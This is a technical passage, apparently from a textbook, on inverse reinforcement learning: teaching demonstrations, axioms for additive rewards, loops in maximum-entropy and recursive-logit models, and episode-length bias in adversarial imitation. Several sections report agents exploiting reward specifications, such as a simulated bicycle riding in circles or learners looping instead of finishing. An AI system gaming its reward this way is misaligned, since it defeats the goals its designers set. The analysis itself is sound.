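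When expert demonstrations are scarce, trajectories from other people may help. Audiffren and colleagues add a penalty for weights that give very different returns to similar trajectories, even ones of unknown quality. They report improvements over the plain maximum-entropy method on simulated highway driving and two gridworlds. One of their similarity measures compares only feature counts, so it would treat the trajectories "mud, plain, mud" and "mud, mud, plain" as the same. If the extra trajectories are unlike anything the expert would do, the penalty can make the result worse.

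### Demonstrations chosen for their counts

So far the demonstrator has simply been doing the task, but a person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which both players receive the person's reward but only the person knows its weights. In one version, the person gives a demonstration and then the robot acts alone. The robot does best by maximising reward under the average of the weights it still considers possible.

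In a small example, paperclips are worth θ each and staples are worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers that staples are better and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each maximizes the total value of both players' items when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), but a person who ignores the robot would do it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

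For larger problems with linear rewards, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose choosing the demonstration that maximises

w·f(τ) − η‖μ_w − f(τ)‖²,

where μ_w is the expected feature count that the robot's model predicts for the true weights, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. The idea is to find one trajectory whose counts resemble the average of a whole distribution.

The yard with the middle route shows why this can help. When c = 1.3, the long route has the highest return, but a robot that sees one long trip and fits the maximum-entropy model infers that c is infinite. The model's expected counts at c = 1.3 are (4.2, 0.8), much closer to the middle route's (4, 1) than to the long route's (5, 0). The rule picks the middle route when η is above about 0.25. The person's return is then 0.3 lower than on the long route, but the robot infers c = 1, which is too low but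 far more useful than an infinite estimate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the teaching rule on a grid where the features were radial basis functions with known centres. They drew 500 random weight vectors and ran the experiment with 3 features and with 10. For each weight vector, a simulated demonstrator started in the middle of the map and either maximised reward or followed the teaching rule. The robot fitted the maximum-entropy model to the demonstration and then acted from a random position. In their illustration, the reward-maximising demonstrator goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstrator also visits a second good area.

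Teaching did significantly better (p < 0.0001) on all three measures: how much reward the robot lost, how closely its predicted trajectories matched the true distribution, and how close its rewards were to the true ones. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer features are easier to teach.

They also varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the demonstrator was. The robot lost least when it assumed behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour predicts the same counts whatever the weights, and one that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same route for many different weights, as it does for every c above 1 in the yard.

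The computed teacher knew the true weights, the features and the robot's learning algorithm, which no human teacher would know. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen feature counts can carry more information than an efficient trip, but not that people choose them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later greatly reduced the computation needed to solve the game and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In their solutions to larger problems, the modelled person also teaches the robot.

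### Which preferences justify a sum

All of this depends on the return being additive, and several authors have worked out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for that to hold. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern for choices between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons never form a cycle. Mixing the same third outcome into both gambles in equal proportion does not change which is better. For any three gambles ranked best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the one in between. Someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if every outcome had a number, its utility, and prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

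If the outcomes are trajectories, these axioms give each trajectory a utility but don't restrict how the utilities relate to one another. The trajectory "mud, plain, mud" could be worth 4 and "mud, mud, plain" could be worth −9. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that we can still write such a utility as a sum by defining each step's reward as the change in utility that the step brings. But that reward depends on everything that happened before. A reward that depends only on the current step requires a further axiom.

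Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add such an axiom in two strengths. The weaker one, memorylessness, requires that the past does not affect which of two futures a person prefers from a given state. Someone who had curry for lunch and therefore prefers pasta for dinner violates it, unless the state records what lunch was. Memoryless preferences lead to a utility of the form

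u(step, then future) = r(step) + m(step) × u(future),

where the multiplier m is positive. A plain sum needs every m to be 1, and for this they use a stronger axiom, additivity. The past must now affect neither which future is better nor how much better it is. Suppose a traveller catches a cold on the first day of a holiday. She still prefers the beach to the museum, but cares only half as much which it is. Her preferences can be memoryless but are not additive. Recording the cold in the state would repair this too, because the rewards of the beach and the museum could then depend on it.

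Bowling and colleagues use an axiom they call temporal indifference. In its simplest form, a fair coin decides between two futures, and the person doesn't mind which of them has an extra step placed in front of it. Writing both sides out with the formula above shows what this does. If the futures have utilities u₁ and u₂, indifference means

½(r + m·u₁) + ½u₂ = ½(r + m·u₂) + ½u₁,

which simplifies to (m − 1)(u₁ − u₂) = 0. Unless all futures are equally good, m must be 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that this form is equivalent to additivity, given the four axioms on gambles.

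In the general form of the axiom, the extra step can shrink the difference between the two futures by a factor γ between 0 and 1. This factor can differ from step to step, so the discount depends on the transition. For example, the extra step could be an uneventful hour of waiting, and the two futures could be a dinner with friends and a visit to the dentist. Wanting the dinner sooner requires γ below 1 for that hour, but wanting to get the dentist over with requires γ above 1, because postponing the visit has to make it worse. Many people want both, and a single discount for the hour cannot represent their preferences.

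A varying discount requires only a small change to inverse reinforcement learning if the designer knows the discounts. The learner multiplies each feature value by all the discounts before it and sums the results to get the feature count, and the return is still w times that count. If the designer doesn't know the discounts, the learner has to fit them too, and it can't compute the counts until it has done so.

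Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, compares pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of finished trajectories, because a finished trajectory doesn't show risks that did not materialise. For example, a trip that nearly went through a dangerous area looks the same as a safe one. Besides the four axioms on gambles, he requires that differences between policies that can never show up in behaviour do not matter, that the distant future matters less and less, and that a plan that is better before an action is still better after it. A person who at midnight prefers to get up at six, but at six prefers to stay in bed, violates the last requirement.

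From these seven axioms, Pitis derives a reward plus a discount that depends on the state and action. This discount can even be above 1 at some steps, provided there is discounting in the long run. The axioms do not imply the fixed discount that most methods assume. In his example, a walker on a cliff has three parallel paths and can jump down a level but never climb back up. The utilities Pitis assigns to the routes satisfy all seven axioms, but a three-state model with a fixed discount, fitted to the best behaviour, ranks two of the paths in the wrong order, whatever the value of the discount.

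These results assume the axioms and don't show that people satisfy them. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue that found little empirical support for discounted additive utility as a description of human behaviour. Bowling and colleagues reply to this kind of evidence that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, so a person can have an additive goal and pursue it irrationally. This is a fair defence of using reward to state goals, but it is less help to an observer who sees only the behaviour and must guess which part of it is error. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn users of inverse reinforcement learning that a reward may not adequately capture an agent's preferences unless those preferences satisfy the axioms.

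The theorems show that a reward exists for each transition, but they don't guarantee that it is a weighted sum of the features on the designer's list, which the model also assumes. For example, if a person's preferences are perfectly additive but they dislike passing close to the wall, a model that only counts steps and mud can't represent those preferences.

A good fit also doesn't show that a demonstrator's preferences are additive. Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and an optimal policy exists, then for any fixed discount below 1, some ordinary reward makes the same policy optimal and gives it the same value. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour could fit that reward perfectly and still be wrong about how the demonstrator ranks inferior options, as in the cliff example. The maximum-entropy model uses those rankings whenever it assigns probabilities to suboptimal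 routes. Choices between two bad routes are therefore a better test of additivity. If the robot's owner consistently prefers mud-plain-mud to mud-mud-plain, the owner's return is not an undiscounted sum of steps and mud.

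## What happens when a feature is counted at every visit

So far, the robot has received a penalty for each visit to a muddy cell. A designer could instead apply the penalty once per trip, using a presence feature that is 1 if the robot entered mud at least once and 0 otherwise. Inverse reinforcement learning infers different weights from the same behaviour under the two choices. If the robot can return to a cell, the count also has no upper limit, while the presence feature never exceeds 1.

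### One charge per cell or one per trip

The short route has a return of −3 − 2c with a count and −3 − c with a presence feature. The long route has a return of −5 in both cases. If an optimal robot takes the long route, c must be at least 1 under the count and at least 2 under the presence feature. The penalty also doubles in the maximum-entropy fit. If nine out of ten trips take the long route, the fitted penalty is 2.1 for each muddy cell under the count or 4.2 for each muddy trip under the presence feature, and both fits reproduce that rate.

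More trips over these two routes cannot distinguish the versions, because every muddy trip crosses exactly two muddy cells. The versions make different predictions when the designer uses the weights in another yard.

| Muddy cells on the shorter route | Extra steps on the dry route | Dry trips predicted, counting cells | Dry trips predicted, presence feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the original yard) | 2 | 90% | 90% |
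| 1 | 3 | 29% | 77% |
| 6 | 8 | 99% | 2% |

Adding the middle route, which has four non-goal cells, one of them muddy, would distinguish the presence feature from the count. Under the presence feature, the middle and short routes incur the same mud penalty, but the middle route is one step longer, so the robot takes the short route 2.7 times as often as the middle one, whatever the value of c. Under the count with c = 2.1, the robot takes the middle route three times as often as the short one.

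Which version to use often depends on why mud is undesirable. If mud drains the battery, each muddy cell adds to the penalty, so a count fits. If somebody has to hose the robot down after any muddy trip, the second muddy cell adds almost nothing, so a presence feature fits better. The presence feature is harder to compute with, because the penalty for entering mud depends on whether the robot is already dirty, and the state has to record that before the backward recursion can work.

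### Rewards that a robot can collect repeatedly

The yard has so far contained only a robot that never turns back. Suppose now that a robot can leave a cell and re-enter it every second step, and that each entry is worth 1. With γ = 0.9, going back and forth for ever is worth

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

This beats a goal that gives a reward of 3 once and ends the episode. A robot that collects the reward of 1 and reaches the goal two steps later gets 1 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.43, which also beats going straight to the goal. Each further round raises the total again, so an optimal robot never goes to the goal.

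Heavier discounting would fix this example, since the robot prefers the goal if γ is below about 0.82. But at γ = 0.8, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a tenth of an immediate one, so the robot would also neglect most future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the goal would have to be worth more than 50 for the robot to prefer it.

In a well-known case with a hand-written reward, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for making progress but did not penalise it for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell recount in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that the agent learned to ride in small circles near the start. Potential shaping avoids this by subtracting reward when the agent moves away, so that a loop adds no net reward.

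Inverse reinforcement learning can compare the robot's feature counts with the demonstrator's, a check that Randløv and Alstrøm's reward lacked. Suppose that in the yard, with γ = 0.9, the demonstrator always takes the long route and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has so far found only the short one. The algorithm's weights are then (0.63, −0.78), which reward the robot for every dry step. A robot that can turn back does best under these weights by wandering over dry cells forever, which gives it a discounted step count of 10, against the demonstrator's 4.1. The algorithm adds this policy to its collection and recomputes the weights as (−0.23, −0.97), under which each step is penalized and the long route is best.

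This correction happens only if the planner can find the loop. If the designer allows only the two direct routes, the algorithm reproduces the demonstrator's choice with the first weights and stops. The step weight then stays positive, which causes harm only if someone uses it to plan for a robot that can turn around.

### Loops in the maximum-entropy model

In the optimal model, a small penalty on every step is enough to rule out loops. The maximum-entropy model gives every feasible trajectory some probability, including trajectories with loops, of which there can be infinitely many. The exponentiated returns of all these trajectories may add up to infinity, in which case they can't be normalized into probabilities.

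Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, illustrate this with a network of three places and a destination. From the start, a traveller can go to a place on the left or a place on the right. From either one, the traveller can continue to the destination or return to the start. Let every link be worth v and write x = exp(v). As before, β is the sum of the exponentiated remaining returns, so it is 1 at the destination. The equations are

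β(left) = β(right) = xβ(start) + x

β(start) = xβ(left) + xβ(right).

Substituting the first line into the second gives

(1 − S) β(start) = S, where S = 2x² = 2 exp(2v).

S is the sum of the exponentiated returns of the two loops. Each additional loop multiplies the trips' combined contribution by S, so the total over all trips is S + S² + S³ + …, which is finite only if S is below 1. The same definition and condition apply when the links have different values.

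If v is the same for every link, it must be below about −0.35. At v = −0.3, the sum over possible trips diverges even though v is negative, because the number of trips doubles with each extra return to the start and the probability weight of each trip doesn't fall fast enough to offset this. Solving the equations anyway gives β(start) = −11.2, which is impossible because a sum of exponentials must be positive.

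| Value of each link, v | S | Expected returns to the start | Trips with no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.10 | no finite answer | none |
| −0.35 | 0.99 | 145 | 0.7% |
| −0.4 | 0.90 | 8.9 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0.74 | 2.8 | 26% |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 73% |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 96% |

Weights that barely avoid the breakdown still give strange predictions. At −0.4, the model predicts that the average traveller will go back to the start almost nine times. In the yard, with a step weight of −1 and c = 2, the total is finite even if the robot can turn back in any cell, but the model then predicts that it will turn back at least once on 62% of trips. If the designer never sees the robot turn back, that is evidence that the weights are too small, and the designer should fit the step weight instead of fixing it at −1.

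Transport researchers know this model as recursive logit. A traveller chooses one road link at a time, judging each by the sum of its own utility, the value of continuing from its end and a random term. In *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020) describe Ziebart and colleagues' model as equivalent to recursive logit. The main difference they identify is that Ziebart's group approximated the values of the states, while transport researchers computed them exactly by solving a system of linear equations.

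Zimmermann and Frejinger also give an example in which loops hardly matter. Four paths lead from an origin to a destination, with lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the utility of a path is minus its length. Adding one link creates a single loop of length 3.5, so S is exp(−3.5), or 0.03. The four loop-free paths together have a probability of 0.97, and trips with two or more loops have a probability of 0.0009. Zimmermann and Frejinger accept that the predicted loops are unrealistic behaviour but point out that such small probabilities make little difference in practice. They add that a modeller who needs loop-free traffic can simulate trips and discard the ones with loops.

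How often the model predicts loops depends on the size of the utilities. If a length of 1 reduced utility by 0.1 instead of 1, S would be exp(−0.35), or 0.70, and only 30% of trips would be free of loops. A modeller therefore has to check the predicted loops again after each fit.

### Estimating weights when the total may be infinite

The usual fitting method solves for the values of the states each time the search tries new weights. This step fails if the total is infinite. In the two-loop network, starting the search with all weights at zero makes S equal to 2, so the step fails immediately.

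Tran and colleagues tested the usual method on simulated road networks with 20 to 50 nodes. The features were travel time and indicators for left turns, right turns and U-turns, and each dataset contained 3,000 trips. On 20 networks without loops, the method always worked, because the backward recursion ends after a fixed number of steps. They then made the roads two-way, which created loops, and ran the method 40 times on each network. The share of successful runs ranged from 2.5% to 85%.

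Their alternative treats the values of the states as unknowns alongside the weights. The equation for each state,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(w·φ(s, a) + V(s′)),

becomes an inequality, with V(s) at least as large as the right-hand side. The average log-likelihood is the return of the observed trips minus the value at their starting point, so the optimiser has a reason to push the values down. If every state is reachable from the start, they come down until each inequality holds as an equality. The problem is now convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. It also has no inner routine to fail, since weights with an infinite total simply lie outside the allowed region.

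This version succeeded in every run on 15 of the 20 networks with loops. On one 50-node network, 47.5% of its runs succeeded, compared with 85% for the usual method, and successful runs took about 400 seconds instead of 11. Tran and colleagues counted a run as successful if it finished with a valid likelihood, so these figures don't measure whether the weights were right. They also generated the trips from a model with a maximum path length, because loops could make the unlimited model fail when generating trips too.

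Tran and colleagues applied the usual method to real trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, whose network has 7,459 links. It failed without the numerical patches that earlier studies had used. They then fitted reduced networks with about 90% of the links removed. On these, the usual method gave a positive log-likelihood, which is impossible because it would mean a probability above 1. The convex method gave a valid result but took 363 seconds, compared with 46 for the usual method.

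Both sets of weights served as starting points for searches on the full network. The search that started from the convex result reached an average log-likelihood of −3.44 per trip, and the other stopped at −4.37. The second search had therefore missed the best weights, although it had apparently converged. Its weight on travel time was −1.59, compared with −2.49 in the first search.

No estimation method can help if every possible weight gives an infinite total. Tran and colleagues construct such a case by giving one feature the value +1 on both links of the left loop and −1 on both links of the right loop, while the links to the destination have fixed rewards. For a weight w,

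S = exp(2w) + exp(−2w),

which is never less than 2. Whatever the sign of w, at least one loop has no cost. The designer has to change the features, for example by adding a cost for every link. At w = 0, any cost above 0.35 is enough, and larger weights need a larger cost.

#### Discounting and limits on length

Discounting guarantees a finite answer for any weights, because a change in distant values has a smaller effect with each step back. In the two-loop network with v = −0.3 and γ = 0.9, the model predicts about 4.3 returns to the start. With v = 0.3, it predicts about 400. Both predictions are finite, but neither believably describes someone trying to reach the destination. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that discounting also changes what utility means. A minute in traffic near the end of a trip counts for less than a minute near the start, which is hard to defend if the traveller planned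 the whole trip in advance.

A maximum trip length also makes the total finite, but the predictions can then depend mainly on the maximum. At v = −0.3, S is 1.10, so trips with n + 1 returns are, as a group, more probable than trips with n. The average number of returns is 5.9 if the model allows up to 10, and 90 if it allows up to 100. At v = −1, raising the limit from 10 to 100 makes almost no difference. A designer can test for this problem by doubling the maximum length and checking whether the predictions change.

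The remaining option is to list the allowed trajectories and leave out those with loops. Zimmermann and Frejinger show how an incomplete list can go wrong, using a simulated network with 15 paths and no loops. The true weight on travel time was −2.00. They fitted a model using each of several lists of paths, adding the path a traveller took to the list for that trip if it was missing.

| Paths on the list | Fitted weight on travel time |
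|---|---|
| 5 | +3.35 |
| 8 | +2.00 |
| 12 | −2.06 |
| 15 | −2.15 |

With the two shortest lists, the fitting algorithm did not converge and the weight had the wrong sign. Paths left out of these lists were added back only when a traveller had chosen them, so people appeared to take these paths whenever they were available. The same would happen if a designer left out all trips with a turn and then added back the few that appeared in the robot's recordings.

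Recursive logit, which includes every path, gave −2.15. It also did well in a second test, giving −2.04 when the simulated travellers considered only 12 paths. However, the three extra paths it included were very unattractive, so this test is weak evidence about networks where the extra trajectories are loops with little penalty. There, it is better to keep all the trajectories and make sure the features can penalize loops enough.

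### Dividing the same trip into more steps

An undiscounted count also depends on how finely the recording divides a trip. Suppose the robot's log has two entries per cell instead of one. The counts double to (6, 4) for the short route and (10, 0) for the long one. If the designer keeps the old weights, every return doubles, and the predicted odds of the long route rise from 9:1 to 81:1. Refitting the weights halves them and restores the old prediction. With a discount factor, the designer also has to replace γ with its square root, so that 0.9 becomes about 0.95, or the robot will look only half as far ahead.

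Pauses cause a similar error. Suppose the robot takes nine long trips and one short one, but stops for four extra time steps in the mud on the short trip. If the log counts time steps, that trip has a mud count of 6 instead of 2. The average rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the fit over the two routes lowers c from 2.1 to 1.4. If the robot stopped because of a fault, the pause is not evidence of how strongly it avoids mud. Counting entries into muddy cells avoids the error, but counting time steps makes sense if time spent in mud is what matters.

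Lengths and durations are safer than numbers of steps because they stay the same however a road is divided. Most of the features in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model counted miles, but the model also had a fixed penalty for each road segment. If a mapmaker splits a segment in two, the fixed penalty doubles while the miles stay the same. Zimmermann and Frejinger mention slope as an attribute that is hard to add up. A hill with a slope of 5% has a total of 5 if it is one link and 10 if it is two, but the total metres climbed are the same either way.

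In the maximum-entropy model, a finer grid can make the sum of exponentiated returns over all trajectories infinite. Splitting each cell of the yard in two and halving the penalty for entering it leaves the returns of both direct routes unchanged. But if the robot can turn back in every new cell, the sum becomes infinite, even though it was finite on the old grid. In a long corridor the robot has two choices in each cell, so the number of trajectories roughly doubles with each step. The penalty per step must therefore be at least log 2, about 0.69, to keep the sum finite. The penalty for a dry step was 1 on the old grid but is only 0.5 on the new one. The designer could prevent the infinite sum by allowing turns only where the old grid allowed them.

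### Episodes that can end early

Once an episode ends, the agent normally collects no more reward. It therefore does better to prolong the episode if every step has a positive reward (survival bias) and to end it quickly if every step has a negative reward (termination bias). These biases matter only if the agent can influence the length of the episode. When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward changes every return equally.

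Much of the evidence comes from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two neural networks against each other. One, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The other is the learner's policy, and its reward for each step depends on D. The method has no list of features, but the learner still adds up rewards over steps, so episode length has the same effect. Two common choices of reward are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

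*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a start, a halfway state and a goal. The demonstrator goes straight to the goal in two moves. A learner goes to the halfway state, returns to the start, and then makes the same two moves as the demonstrator. A discriminator trained on both gives D = 1/2 for the first move, 2/3 for the move into the goal and 0 for the move back. With the always-positive reward and γ = 0.99, the direct trip is worth 1.78 and the trip with a loop 2.44, because the learner gets nothing for moving back but collects the reward for the first move twice. The direct trip is worth more only if γ is below about 0.73.

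Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derive a similar threshold for an ideal discriminator that pays R for the demonstrator's action and 0 for anything else. Instead of taking the last step and collecting R, the learner can alternate between a wrong action and a right one. Measured from the time of that last step, this is worth

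γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²),

which is at least R when γ is 0.618 or more. Most applications use a discount factor close to 1.

#### How much the sign of the reward can do

Kostrikov and colleagues measured survival bias on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner received the same positive reward at each step and no information from demonstrations. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything about what the demonstrator values.

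With the same positive reward, a learner given 600 human demonstrations completely failed to imitate them on tasks with a simulated robot arm. The aim in these tasks was to reach a block or push it next to another one in as few steps as possible.

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by letting the method learn a reward for the time after the episode ends. They added a terminal state that continues forever and an input that marks it, so the discriminator can learn whether demonstrators tend to reach the end sooner than the learner does. With this change, the method quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations on the arm tasks.

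For a linear reward, a short calculation shows what the change does. If the terminal state pays r per step from time T onwards, its discounted total is

γᵀr/(1 − γ) = r/(1 − γ) − r(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹).

The first term is the same for every trajectory that starts at time 0. The second subtracts r for each step before the end. A terminal reward is therefore equivalent to a feature that equals 1 at every step of the episode and whose weight can be positive or negative. A designer who already has such a feature gains nothing from adding the terminal reward. Problems can arise if the designer leaves the feature out, or uses only non-negative features and forces all their weights to have the same sign.

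#### Several ways for an episode to end

Jena and colleagues object that a single terminal reward is the same for good and bad endings. In the added state, every input except the marker is zero, so the agent receives the same reward from then on whether it reached a goal or fell into lava. They compared several rewards in five small gridworlds, using 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. In the first two worlds, an episode can end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, the agent can also end it by failing, such as by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

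| Reward | Empty room | Key and door | Find the red door | Red door, then blue | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned terminal reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

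The third row shows termination bias on its own. With a constant negative reward and no information from demonstrations, the agent always reached the goal in the empty room, since that was the only way to stop receiving the negative reward. In the world with four doors, opening any door ended the episode. Jena and colleagues explain that the agent went to the nearest one, which would be red a quarter of the time. Their text reports a success rate of 25%, but their table gives 38%.

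The learned terminal reward succeeded 26% of the time in that world, which is what an agent would achieve if it could not tell the doors apart. However, confusion between endings cannot explain why it succeeded only 83% of the time in the world with a key and a door, where only the goal ends the episode early. Jena and colleagues had adapted the method to a different training algorithm, and it learned more slowly there, so some of its failures may come from incomplete training. They also ran each experiment only three times. A designer who chooses features by hand can avoid the confusion by giving each kind of ending its own indicator, but must know all the kinds in advance.

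The reward in the last row is log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the discriminator rates the demonstrator as the more likely source and negative otherwise. Jena and colleagues call this reward neutral and show that if a right action gives a reward of R and a wrong one gives −R, alternating between the two is never better than finishing. However, real discriminators don't give such balanced rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues note that early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's actions, so most of these rewards are negative and the learner may end its episodes early.

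*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) shows this weakness. It tested the three forms on six simulated movement tasks with five demonstrations each, where a score of 1 matches the expert. Episodes have a fixed length in HalfCheetah and Reacher, but a fall or a bad posture ends them in the other four tasks.

| Task | Can end early | Always positive | Always negative | Positive or negative |
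|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reacher | no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The success of the positive reward can be reconciled with Kostrikov and colleagues' results, although Wang and Li present them as conflicting. The arm tasks rewarded finishing quickly, while four of these six rewarded staying upright. When the episode length was fixed, all three forms did about equally well.

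Keeping the reward positive was not enough by itself. Wang and Li also tried exp(D), which gives a reward of at least 1 for every step, however unlike the demonstrator it is. It scored about 0 on Ant and 0.2 on Walker2d, while D itself, which can fall to 0, scored 1.1 on both. They suggest that the guaranteed reward harms early training. The learner gets most of its reward just for continuing, so the difference between a good step and a bad one has less influence on what it learns.

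## Alternatives to the sum

A feature count gives every visit to a state the same value, apart from discounting, whatever the robot did earlier. Two questions show whether a task fits this. Would a visit be worth more or less if the robot had been in that state before? Would it be worth more or less if the earlier steps had come in a different order? If the answer is no both times, for every state, a sum can represent the task. In symbols, adding a step to a trajectory must always change the trajectory feature F by an amount that depends only on that step:

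F(τ, then step) − F(τ) = φ(step).

Here is the test applied to four household tasks.

| Task | Effect of earlier steps | What the state has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel once | A second visit to the customer is worth nothing | Whether the robot still has the parcel |
| Never enter the bedroom | Depends on what "never" means | Nothing, or whether the robot has been in |
| Photograph each room | A second photograph of the same room is worth nothing | Which rooms the robot has photographed |
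| Keep the steepest climb low | A 4% slope costs nothing after a 6% slope | The steepest slope so far |

The rule against entering the bedroom is ambiguous. If each entry wakes the sleeper again, the designer should count entries. If the sleeper cannot get back to sleep after the first entry, a presence feature fits better. If the rule has no exceptions, the designer can delete the bedroom from the map, which needs no memory. The choice between a count and a presence feature matters once the robot has entered by accident, because only the count penalizes entering again.

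Whether a task is additive also depends on what the state includes. If the simulator already tracks the parcel, the reward function can reward the move that delivers it, and a plain sum works.

### Four trajectory features

The maximum-entropy formula works for any vector f(τ) of trajectory features, not only sums. The gradient is still the average of f over the demonstrations minus its average under the model. The difficulty is computing the model's average, which backward recursion does efficiently for sums.

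For a state feature that is 0 or 1, the presence feature is

presence(τ) = maxₜ φ(sₜ).

The recursion needs separate values for a clean robot and a dirty one, which doubles the number of states. With the earlier penalty of 4.2 per muddy trip, the robot is penalized 1 + 4.2 for the first muddy cell on the short route and only 1 for the second.

If φ can take other values, such as the slope of a path, the same formula gives its maximum. One route might have four slopes of 3%, and another a single slope of 8% between two flat stretches. A penalty on the sum favours the second route, because its slopes add up to 8 rather than 12, while a penalty on the steepest slope favours the first. The minimum works the same way and suits features such as the closest approach to a pedestrian or the lowest battery level.

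Backward recursion fails here because the best way to finish depends on the steepest slope the robot has already climbed. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step plus 1 per percentage point of the steepest slope on the whole path. From one cell, the robot can finish in four steps over a 5% slope or in six steps over a 2% slope. If the path so far was flat, the penalties are 9 and 8, not counting earlier steps, so the longer finish is better. If the robot has already climbed a 6% slope, they are 10 and 12, so the shorter finish is better. The state therefore has to include the steepest slope so far. Each step's penalty can then include any increase in that slope, and the increases add up to the maximum. With ten slope levels, 100 cells become 1,000 states.

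There is one shortcut. The shortest-path recursion that Zimmermann and Frejinger describe sets the cost C(i) of finishing from place i to the smallest value of cᵢⱼ + C(j) over the next places j. If only the steepest slope matters and every move succeeds, the planner can replace the addition with a maximum:

C(i) = minⱼ max(cᵢⱼ, C(j)).

This finds a best route without any memory. It does not give the maximum-entropy probabilities, which depend on all the other routes too.

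The average per step divides the total by the length T of the trajectory:

average(τ) = (1/T) Σₜ φ(sₜ).

Adding two unnecessary dry moves to the yard's short route lowers its average mud from 0.5 to 0.33. If the weight on the average is −3, this detour raises the reward by 0.5, so the longer route scores higher unless each step carries a penalty of at least 0.25. When all trips have the same length, the average is a rescaled sum and the recursion is unchanged. When lengths vary but every move succeeds, the designer can run the recursion once for each possible length T, with φ/T in place of φ, and add up the results. When outcomes are random, the trip's length isn't known in advance, so the state must include both the number of steps and the running total.

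For repeat visits that are worth progressively less, one simple form multiplies the value by a factor ρ at each visit. After n visits the feature is

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0 this is a presence feature, and as ρ approaches 1 it becomes a count. With ρ = 0.5, the two muddy cells of the short route give the feature a value of 1.5. If an optimal robot takes the long route, c must be at least 1.33, compared with 1 under the count and 2 under the presence feature. The recursion has to track the number of visits so far, but at ρ = 0.5 the designer can stop counting at five, since the sixth visit adds only 0.03.

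Diminishing returns are harder to handle when the contributions of different states overlap. Suppose two viewpoints each show ten cells of a room, and six of those cells are visible from both. Whichever viewpoint the robot photographs first adds ten cells, and the other adds four. A function is submodular if adding an item to a collection never gains more than adding it to a subset of that collection. Prajapat and colleagues study planning for such rewards under the name submodular reinforcement learning. An exact recursive solution would require tracking which cells the robot has photographed, and 30 cells give over a billion combinations. A planner can instead choose the largest immediate gain at each step, but that may take the robot far from everything it still has to photograph. No known efficient method works in general, because even deciding whether a robot can visit n different cells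 in n steps is a well-known hard problem. A designer who fits weights to such features has to estimate their average values under the model from simulated trajectories.

### Adding memory to the state

In all these cases, adding memory to the state makes the feature a sum over steps again. For "photograph each room", the designer adds one bit per room and rewards its change from 0 to 1 at the first photograph. With 100 cells and three rooms, there are 100 × 2³ = 800 states. The weights still multiply ordinary feature counts, so the earlier methods apply unchanged. However, each additional room doubles the number of states, so ten rooms need 102,400 and twenty need about 105 million.

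The memory only has to record what can affect later rewards. If the robot must photograph the three rooms in a fixed order, it needs only a count of the rooms photographed so far, so 400 states are enough.

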